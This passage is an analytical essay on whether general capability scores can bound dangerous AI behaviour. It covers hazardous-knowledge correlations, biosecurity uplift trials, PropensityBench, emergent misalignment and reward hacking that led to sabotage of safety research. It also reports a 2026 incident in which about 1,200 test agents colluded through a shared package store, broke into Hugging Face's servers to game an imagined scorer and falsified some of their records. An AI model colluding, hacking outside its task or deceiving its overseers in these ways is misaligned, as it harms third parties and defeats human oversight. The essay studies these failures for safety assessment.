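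They used the first principal component of scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks as each model's general score. This component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in the 26 chat models' benchmark scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the general score and the score on each safety benchmark.

Ren and colleagues give safer behaviour a higher score. The table reverses their signs, so a positive number means that more capable models showed more of the danger.

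| Danger | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge of hacking | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 0.81 |
| Repeating the user's preferred answer | 0.67 |
| Ethical violations in text adventure games | 0.53 |
| Giving in to prompts designed to defeat refusals (three methods) | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Social bias (three tests) | −0.33 to 0.37 |
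| Repeating common misconceptions | −0.81 |
| Misjudging everyday ethical questions | −0.82 |

The first three rows are good evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability. The general score accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variance in the 12 ordinary benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The tests of hazardous knowledge correlated with it about as strongly. Anyone who knew how good a 2024 model was at general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning could have made a fair guess at how much it knew about dangerous biology.

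This is less surprising given that WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, is a multiple-choice exam, as are several of the benchmarks behind the general score. WMDP's questions are also only a proxy for dangerous work, since answering them doesn't require doing any.

The models also differed enormously, which raises these correlations just as it does those between ordinary benchmarks. They included Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3 70B, with 140 times as many. If the models' general scores were spread only a quarter as widely and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.86 would fall to:

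r = (0.86 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.86² + 0.86² × 0.25²) ≈ 0.39

A company comparing its new model with the previous one usually faces a narrow range like this. It could tell from the general score that both models are far more dangerous than a small model from 2024, but it could not reliably tell which has more hacking knowledge.

The rest of the table fits a single axis less well. More capable models repeated fewer misconceptions but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Resistance to prompts that defeat a model's refusals was only weakly related to capability. Some of these rows measure propensity, which needs separate treatment, but they show that neither higher nor lower general ability is safer on every measure. Ren and colleagues also found that they could not predict from verbal arguments which benchmarks would follow general ability, and they recommend that all designers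 of safety benchmarks measure this relationship.

Ren and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from models that answered questions with little use of tools, and developers have since changed their training methods. Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations when training methods change.

### Hacking has moved faster than the general index

A dangerous ability can start improving faster while general ability keeps improving at its old rate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The institute said that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The newest models were above its earlier trend.

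Epoch AI's general index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate of about 14 a year since September 2024.

The two rates can't be compared directly, because one is for task length and the other is for an index whose scale Epoch AI chose. But if one rate changes without a matching change in the other, the relationship between them has shifted. Suppose the index rises steadily by 15 points a year, and an assessor knows from past data that hacking tasks double in length every six months. The assessor would expect tasks to become four times as long with a 15-point rise. If the doubling time has fallen to four months, they will become eight times as long, and the assessor will have had no reason to revise the forecast from the general index alone.

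A few unusually strong models can also make a trend appear to change when it hasn't, so confirming the finding will take several more releases. But a real change is plausible. CSIS points out that hacking takes place entirely on computers, where a model can act directly, and that developers train models heavily on easily checked skills such as coding. Other dangers have obstacles that better reasoning doesn't remove. Even if a model can write propaganda in bulk or explain how to enrich uranium, its user still has to find an audience or obtain centrifuges.

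Danger also depends on the defenders. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in within hours instead of days. A model better at finding flaws can help whoever uses it first, and measuring the model alone cannot show who that will be.

### Systems that have no general score

Some AI systems can't be placed on a scale of general ability. Evo 2, for example, learned from about nine trillion units of DNA instead of ordinary text. It can generate long genetic sequences, but it can't sit an exam in English or solve a coding problem, so a benchmark average isn't a useful measure of what it can do.

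*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what such systems can do. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. CSIS reports that the researchers made and tested nearly 300. Evo 2's developers had left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful human viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. The further training increased a dangerous ability in a model that still had no general ability, as benchmarks measure it.

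In an older and even simpler case, drug developers had a program that designed molecules and avoided toxic ones. Researchers changed it to seek toxic molecules instead, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of possible poisons, some already known. The program would have scored zero on a test of general ability both before and after the change.

These examples are a serious objection to using only a general threshold, but they aren't evidence that such programs can already cause a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed it in the laboratory. The bacterial virus designs that worked were close relatives of known viruses, and experts made them in a well-equipped laboratory.

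METR's third requirement, about chemical and biological training data, seems designed for this gap, but it covers only the company's own model. A general-purpose model may be able to operate someone else's specialised program. One analysis in the review by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those judged potentially dangerous were fully open source. A model's general score would not show which of these tools it can access through its harness.

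### From exam questions to laboratory work

General-purpose models now do very well on written tests of biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, the best model scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software tools and three practical tasks: designing DNA fragments, disguising a DNA order to get past suppliers' safety checks, and programming a laboratory robot to join fragments together. Every model beat the median human expert on all three, though results were weakest where no published method existed. In a real laboratory, programs written by o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, a result compatible with a true success rate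 as low as 37 per cent.

The comparison with experts favours the models somewhat. The experts had at most five hours per job. They averaged between 20 and 33 per cent, partly because the jobs required programming as well as biology. Someone who joins DNA fragments by hand every day might still fail to write a working program for the robot.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. In the trial, 153 novices, some using mid-2025 language models and others using only the internet, attempted laboratory tasks that represent parts of the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. But Chan and colleagues report that the AI group made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

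The headline figures are very uncertain, because they correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

A rough 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A trial of this size would probably have missed the effect even if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 12 per cent. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

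The trial is also out of date, because its models were about a year older than GPT-6 Astra and models have improved greatly since then. Some researchers argue that such trials understate the danger because people exaggerate how much hands-on experience matters. They report that newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. A beginner could still fail with accurate guidance, so their objection is a reason to repeat the trial with newer models but can't replace it.

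AI makes a much clearer difference on tasks that end with a written answer. Across eight sets of biology tasks done on computers, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In another study, which CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus. If 10 per cent succeed without AI, about 34 per cent would succeed with it. Most general benchmarks also end with a written answer or a working program, so a general score is likely to be a better guide to how much AI helps with written tasks than to how much it helps with physical work.

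### A task with four necessary steps

Many harmful projects require several steps, and failure at any one of them stops the project. A system's average score doesn't show whether it is likely to fail at one of the steps. Suppose a project has four steps, such as planning, design, writing software and physical work. If the steps are independent and the system gets one try at each, its chance of completing the project is the product of the four success rates.

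| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Uneven system | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Uneven system, with a skilled person doing step 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The two systems have the same average, but the even one is six times as likely to succeed alone. If a person who never fails at the last step helps, the uneven system becomes far more dangerous, while the even system's chance of success rises only to 0.7³, or 0.34. An assessor who compared the systems working alone would rank them in the wrong order for this user.

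The jaggedness index would distinguish the two systems, but it wouldn't show which step is weak or whether a likely user could make up for it. CSIS makes a similar point by comparing what someone needs to cause harm to the rungs of a ladder. Everyone who wants to cause harm already has some rungs, such as money, materials, training or a laboratory, and AI adds others. A novice may still have a large gap near the top, while a state laboratory may need only one rung.

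The laboratory trial tested only novices, which limits what it can show. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They want evaluators to report results separately for each kind of user. A chart of AI danger would then need axes for the user as well as the model.

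Repeated tries can also get a system past a step it usually fails. If the uneven system can try the last step ten times and recognise success, its chance of completing the project rises from 0.04 to 0.31. The same success rate per try can mean very different levels of danger in different fields, because ten tries at breaking into a computer may take minutes if nobody notices, while ten tries at a laboratory procedure can take months and use up scarce materials.

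Progress on the weakest step raises the chance of success far more than progress on the others. If the first three steps became perfect, the average would rise from 0.70 to 0.76, but the chance of success would rise only from 0.04 to 0.05. If the last step rose from 0.05 to 0.50 instead, the average would reach 0.81 and the chance of success 0.38. Someone tracking only the average would see a slightly larger improvement in the second case and miss that the danger had grown about tenfold.

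### What a general score can still warn of

An average does set some limit. For a given average, the product of the four success rates is highest when all four are equal, so a system that averages 0.7 on these steps can complete the project alone at most 24 per cent of the time. If one of its rates is zero, it has no chance of doing so. The next table gives the highest possible chance of success when a person reliably takes over some of the steps.

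| System's own average over the four steps | Working alone | A person does one step | A person does two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The limit is useful for a system that averages 0.3, even if someone helps with one step. If the system averages 0.7, help with one step makes the limit very loose, and help with two removes it. The calculation also assumes that the average covers the four steps the project needs. A benchmark average usually covers many other tasks and leaves out the physical steps, so it supports an even weaker limit.

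This partly supports METR's approach for weak general-purpose models. A model that does badly at reading, reasoning and programming will probably do badly at most steps of a dangerous project, and the correlations with hazardous knowledge are consistent with this. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a model behind the leaders can usually be cleared by comparing it with an earlier model. It makes an exception for new abilities, such as operating a computer or using images to help with laboratory work, which may need separate tests even if the model's general scores are low.

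Defenders of a general index can also reply that it can serve as a warning of danger even if it doesn't bound it. As general ability rises, models tend to improve at many steps at once, including some of their weakest, so the lowest success rate in a chain is likely to rise eventually, even if nobody knows when. A company can therefore repeat its specific tests whenever the index rises substantially. METR's template has a similar schedule, with new tests whenever a model has had at least four times the effective training computation of the last one tested, and at least every six months.

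The reply is persuasive as long as companies test more when the score rises and don't test less when it holds steady. Hacking ability can start improving faster even if the index doesn't, and a biological model can become more dangerous even if it has no index value. A general threshold also stops being useful once models have passed it. Most leading models today would presumably exceed limits based on the best scores of early 2024, so they would all need the full tests, and the threshold wouldn't help a company choose between them.

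OpenAI now uses a model's general capability to decide when to monitor it. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires automatic monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring checks all the text the model produces, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI can start monitoring a new model without knowing which dangerous skills it has, but must still judge correctly whether the model is as capable as Sol.

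## What else does dangerous behaviour depend on?

OpenAI's monitoring rule depends on a model's capability, but a capability does harm only when someone uses it or the model uses it unasked. Two equally capable models may behave differently when a task goes wrong, and the same model may behave well or badly depending on its instructions. A chart of dangerous behaviour would therefore need an axis for propensity as well as capability, and perhaps more axes for the model's circumstances. Detailed records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show what those circumstances can be.

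### Measuring what a model would do

To measure propensity alone, testers have to stop differences in skill from affecting the result. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving models ready-made tools. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, that are both supposed to complete it. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, so using them has no real effect.

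The scenarios cover hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources. The safe tool always fails and returns an error message about a fault in the system behind it. If the model doesn't choose the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 more messages, each more insistent than the last, with the later ones coming from more senior people. There are six kinds of pressure: deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the model's own future, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. Running every scenario with each kind of pressure gives 5,874 tests. A model's score is the share of tests in which it chooses the harmful tool.

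| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

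Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the harmful tool almost equally often without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The last column shows the results when the tool had a different name but the same function and warnings. With that change, o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled. When the researchers asked, the models identified the harmful tool as forbidden more than 99 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results.

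The effect of pressure is harder to isolate than the table suggests. The scores with pressure count a harmful choice in any of 13 rounds, while the baseline covers only the first. If GPT-4o had kept the same 4.7 per cent risk in every round, its chance of at least one harmful choice would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 0.47

That is almost exactly its actual score, so extra rounds alone could account for the rise. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's harmful choices came straight after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. But a neutral reminder of the unfinished job might have had the same effect. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual score, so pressure or repeated failure must have made that model more likely to give in. A baseline of 13 rounds with neutral messages would show how much of the rise was due to pressure.

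The percentages also don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Models can't finish the job in these tests without breaking the rules, but they can finish most real tasks honestly.

General ability was almost no guide to the scores. Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's safety (100 minus its score with pressure) with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, correlated with general ability at 0.81 to 0.88 in the *Safetywashing* study. With only 12 models, the 95 per cent interval for the 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. (Even the sign is uncertain, because a caption in the paper describes the weak positive correlation as one between ability and harmful choices.)

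Scores are much more consistent across the four domains. Across eleven of the models, the scores for biology and hacking correlate at 0.92, although models chose the harmful tool more often in hacking. A model that misbehaved more than its rivals in one domain usually did so in the others, though Sehwag and colleagues emphasise the differences between domains. Within this test, one variable for propensity would describe much of the difference between models if the testers held the pressure and the tool names fixed.

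*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), published four months earlier, tested 18 models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and in seven areas of risk. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion, which seems at first to link danger more closely to general progress. Most models were in the safe zone for self-replication and deceptive scheming, but some reasoning models were in the warning zone.

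The two results can both be right, because several of the Lab's tests measure ability, or a mixture of ability and willingness. A test that counts successful break-ins will rate a more skilled model as less safe, even if the model is no more inclined to attack anyone. Suppose two models each attempt a break-in in 40 per cent of runs, but one succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts and the other in 15 per cent. The test would record break-ins in 30 per cent of runs for the first and 6 per cent for the second. Only a separate count of attempts would show that the models were equally inclined to attack. Shanghai AI Lab also declined to assign collusion to a zone, saying that nobody can assess it from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk alone.

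### Training that spreads

Further training can quickly change a model's propensities, as Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

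On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

A control model trained on the same requests with secure code behaved normally. So did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't be the cause, and what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, helped with them much more often than the original model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The original model, trained on flawed code, still refused most harmful requests. Complying with harmful requests and giving misaligned answers to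 ordinary questions are evidently separate propensities, so a single variable would miss some of the difference between these models.

In a further experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular marker. The resulting model often gave misaligned answers when the marker was present but almost never when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know the marker would have found a well-behaved model.

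Later work showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require a highly capable model. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed it. Several teams have also found directions inside models that correlate with it.

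These experiments used deliberately bad examples, which few developers would choose. Researchers at Anthropic came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats earned a reward. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that the training had not rewarded, including trying to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of trials. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on some tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour.

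Unrelated kinds of misbehaviour rise together, which helps anyone drawing an envelope because a few measurements could be used to detect the risk of many kinds. But one small change in training can greatly alter a model's propensity to misbehave, so every measurement has to be repeated after each change.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack, then retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

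However, the agents could all install software packages from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages in the store.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the proof code for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received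 full marks.

Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive or tamper with this imaginary scorer. Some risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought its private files might show how the scoring worked. On 11 July one agent found a way to obtain confidential data from the company's servers and shared it, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

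They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in, and connected the two the next day.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. At least one called it malicious and stayed out. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave information about the scorer as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents.

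These counts are approximate, because the investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long records to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had successfully falsified some of their actions, apparently as small tests. The agents had worked on tampering to fool the scorer, but it could also mislead investigators, a problem that aircraft flight recorders don't have.

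### Which variables mattered?

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to Sol, so size alone would not have suggested that it was much more dangerous than Sol. The reports point to several other variables, but differ on how easily anyone could have measured each one.

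**Incentives in the task.** No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Testers could have measured this variable beforehand. ExploitGym's developers had already estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks might be impossible. The agents' false belief about the scorer was much harder to foresee because it appears nowhere in the task's settings. A list of incentives would have to include what agents think will earn a reward, and these agents may have picked up their belief from a published paper.

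**Duration.** Some agents had the budget to run for several days, and agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to use the message board. Testers set this allowance, so it is easy to record. Its effect is harder to learn from short tests, because an agent may stop before it has tried every honest approach. Harder tasks also take longer, so the reports can't fully separate the effects of time and difficulty.

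**The number of agents in contact.** Suppose that 1,200 isolated agents each have a 1-in-1,200 chance of finding a way into a company's systems. On average, one of them will. If they share a message board, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only 63 per cent, but that one can tell the others. If 700 then join in, the expected number of attackers is:

0.63 × 700 ≈ 440

The agents' individual abilities and propensities are the same in both cases, so no number of single-agent tests would reveal the difference. The rule that 3,000 trials without a failure imply a failure rate below one in 1,000 doesn't apply, because it requires independent trials. METR adds that the group passed milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

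OpenAI knew how many agents it had launched but thought none were in contact with each other. Its models had learned during training to work together through an official tool for that purpose. OpenAI believes this habit spread to improvised channels, and training then rewarded it.

Dangerous behaviour also depends on what an agent's permissions allow in practice. The agents had permission to install software packages, but the shared store also let them leave notes for one another and, once they had found flaws in it, reach the internet. OpenAI had already repaired the store once. After agents overloaded it on 4 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the known gaps and let hacking tests resume on 7 July, but agents had a new message board the next day. Similarly, after the developer of the Go program KataGo repaired one weakness, attackers found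 a variant of it. Testers can list the permissions they grant, but to know everything those permissions allow, they would have to know every flaw in the software that enforces them.

**Propensity.** When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind the attack, it found that cheating and the probing of forbidden systems had both increased as training went on. This behaviour was sometimes rewarded. One agent, for example, gained unauthorised control of its computer to change the date on a social media post, because the task required a date that the website didn't let it set.

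The total rate of unauthorised communication between agents hardly changed during this training, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply, so anyone tracking only the total would have missed the rise. The records needed for a better measure existed before July, but OpenAI reviewed them for this purpose only afterwards.

**Harness and instructions.** After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its usual instructions, though the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even if the figure is right, the remaining risk depends on the starting rate and the number of uses. A 100-fold fall from 10 per cent would leave a rate of 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 cases in a million similar runs.

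Signs of several of these variables had appeared earlier. Agents in training had left one another notes in the package store as early as May, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. On 27 June, during an ExploitGym test, a security alarm led staff to an improvised message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI could therefore have learned about the message boards from its own records before the attack.

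### Badly arranged tests, or a missing axis?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. The company had turned safeguards off on purpose, and it never intended to release the model that led the attack. When it later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' recorded actions, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous ones. On this account, most of the variables are flaws in how the test was set up, which a company can correct without a new theory of what makes models dangerous.

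That is a reasonable account of why the attack happened when it did. It is less reassuring about ordinary use, where people also give agents jobs that turn out to be impossible and tools that don't work, and companies run many agents for long periods. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute.

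A defender of the envelope can reply that these cases show it is missing a variable, propensity, which researchers now know how to measure. PropensityBench scores rose and fell together across very different dangers, and emergent misalignment affects many kinds of behaviour at once. A company could therefore test propensity as well as capability and require an acceptable result on both. It could also test the model under the worst conditions it expects, as engineers test a wing at its limit load.

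This would be a real improvement, but one score per model wouldn't be enough. In PropensityBench, the harmful choices of one model ranged from 4 to 78 per cent depending on pressure and repeated failure, and renaming a tool changed another's by more than 40 points. A more accurate description would give propensity as a function of the conditions:

P(harmful action) = f(model, task, permissions, duration, contact with other agents, instructions)

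Testers can set some of these conditions precisely, but the task and the instructions are texts that can vary without limit. Testers also can't vary one condition at a time and add up the effects, because the conditions interact. An impossible task probably does little harm if the agent has only ten minutes, and a message board does little if every agent can finish its job honestly. Each condition may look harmless until the two occur together, much as no single rudder input on Flight 587 was necessarily dangerous.

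Before July 2026, researchers had named most of the variables but had not listed the dangerous combination of them. In 2025 PropensityBench listed "undesirable coordination" among its dangers and made the safe way of doing a job fail, and Shanghai AI Lab had a category for collusion. But PropensityBench measured coordination by offering a single agent a harmful tool, and the Lab's collusion test was about fraud on social networks. Neither reproduced hundreds of agents helping one another to cheat on a test.

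The investigation also leaves open whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents should examine this question. It was outside the terms METR agreed with OpenAI. Answering it now would be difficult, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model that led the attack, and its own researchers can no longer run it.

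## Could limits on a few internal directions bound behaviour?

Benchmarks and propensity tests measure only what a model does. Anyone who runs a model can also record and change the numbers it computes before it produces an answer. If people could tell from a few of those numbers when a model was about to misbehave, software could keep those few within a safe range whatever the task, permissions or instructions.

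Modern airliners have a comparable system called envelope protection. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to a computer, which moves the elevators, rudder and other surfaces. The computer has limits on quantities such as angle of attack and load factor, and on many aircraft it keeps the aircraft within them even when the pilot commands more. A startled pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get as much lift as the wing can safely produce, without stalling.

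The protection depends on accurate measurements. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack. The computer pushed the nose down in response, and the sudden dives injured more than 100 people. Many aircraft also drop some protections when their computers detect failed sensors, so pilots can be without them during a malfunction.

### Activations and directions

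A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers. For each piece, each layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction in that space is a particular mix of the numbers, and the list's projection onto that direction measures how much of the mix it contains.

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing averages. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 3) when a model gave frank answers and (2, 7) when it flattered the user. The difference is (3, −4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, −0.8), and the projection of an activation h is:

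⟨h, v⟩ = 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂

Frank answers then average 0.6 and flattering ones −4.4. A developer could watch this number for signs of flattery. They could also make the model franker by adding a multiple of v to the activations, a technique researchers call steering.

Subtracting averages always produces a direction, whether or not it is useful. If the flattering answers happened to be longer, v might mostly measure length. Steering is a way to check, because a direction that has nothing to do with flattery shouldn't change how much the model flatters.

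### How many directions does a behaviour need?

The best-known result of this kind is about refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but mostly complied once researchers removed one direction from their activations at every layer. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

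Later researchers found more than one direction linked to refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. They also found that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals, could stop a model from refusing even when the model still registered the request as harmful.

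*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But when the researchers removed directions instead, several components of refusal remained.

These results are compatible. A pilot can slow an aircraft with the throttle alone, although its speed also depends on the flaps and landing gear. Likewise, one direction can be enough to change a behaviour that has several causes, but bounding that behaviour requires accounting for all the causes.

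Personality traits also seem to have directions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted them for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that the process starts from only a written description of the trait. Developers can use the resulting vectors to monitor or suppress a trait. Later researchers built ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions from psychology.

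There is similar evidence for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in other ways too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) cites 2025 work by Miles Wang and colleagues in which this change appeared as a shift along persona directions. If many kinds of misbehaviour share a direction, limiting movement along it might reduce them all.

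### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a language model to play a helpful character, the Assistant, but the model can play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from this character, then limited that movement.

They used three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five descriptions of each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role, and another language model judged which answers were in character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, and also for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

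v = average for the normal Assistant − average over the fully played roles

Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the role averages. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The first component ranged from characters such as ghosts and bards to evaluators and consultants, with the Assistant near the evaluators' end. At the middle layer, it was within about 45 degrees of the Assistant Axis (cosine above 0.71). But the components of this "persona space" explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations during ordinary chat. The researchers think the rest probably relates to the content and wording of the answers.

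In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding and moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position after one answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the next question (r = 0.39 to 0.52), which accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. The role a model played explained some of the remaining variance. Models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

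To keep a model near the Assistant end, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection τ and applied this rule to every piece of text:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

They call this activation capping, although here the limit is a minimum. In the example with two numbers, suppose τ is −1 and an activation is (3, 6). Its projection is −3, which is 2 below the limit, so the rule adds 2v. This gives (4.2, 4.4), whose projection is −1. The rule does not change activations already above the limit.

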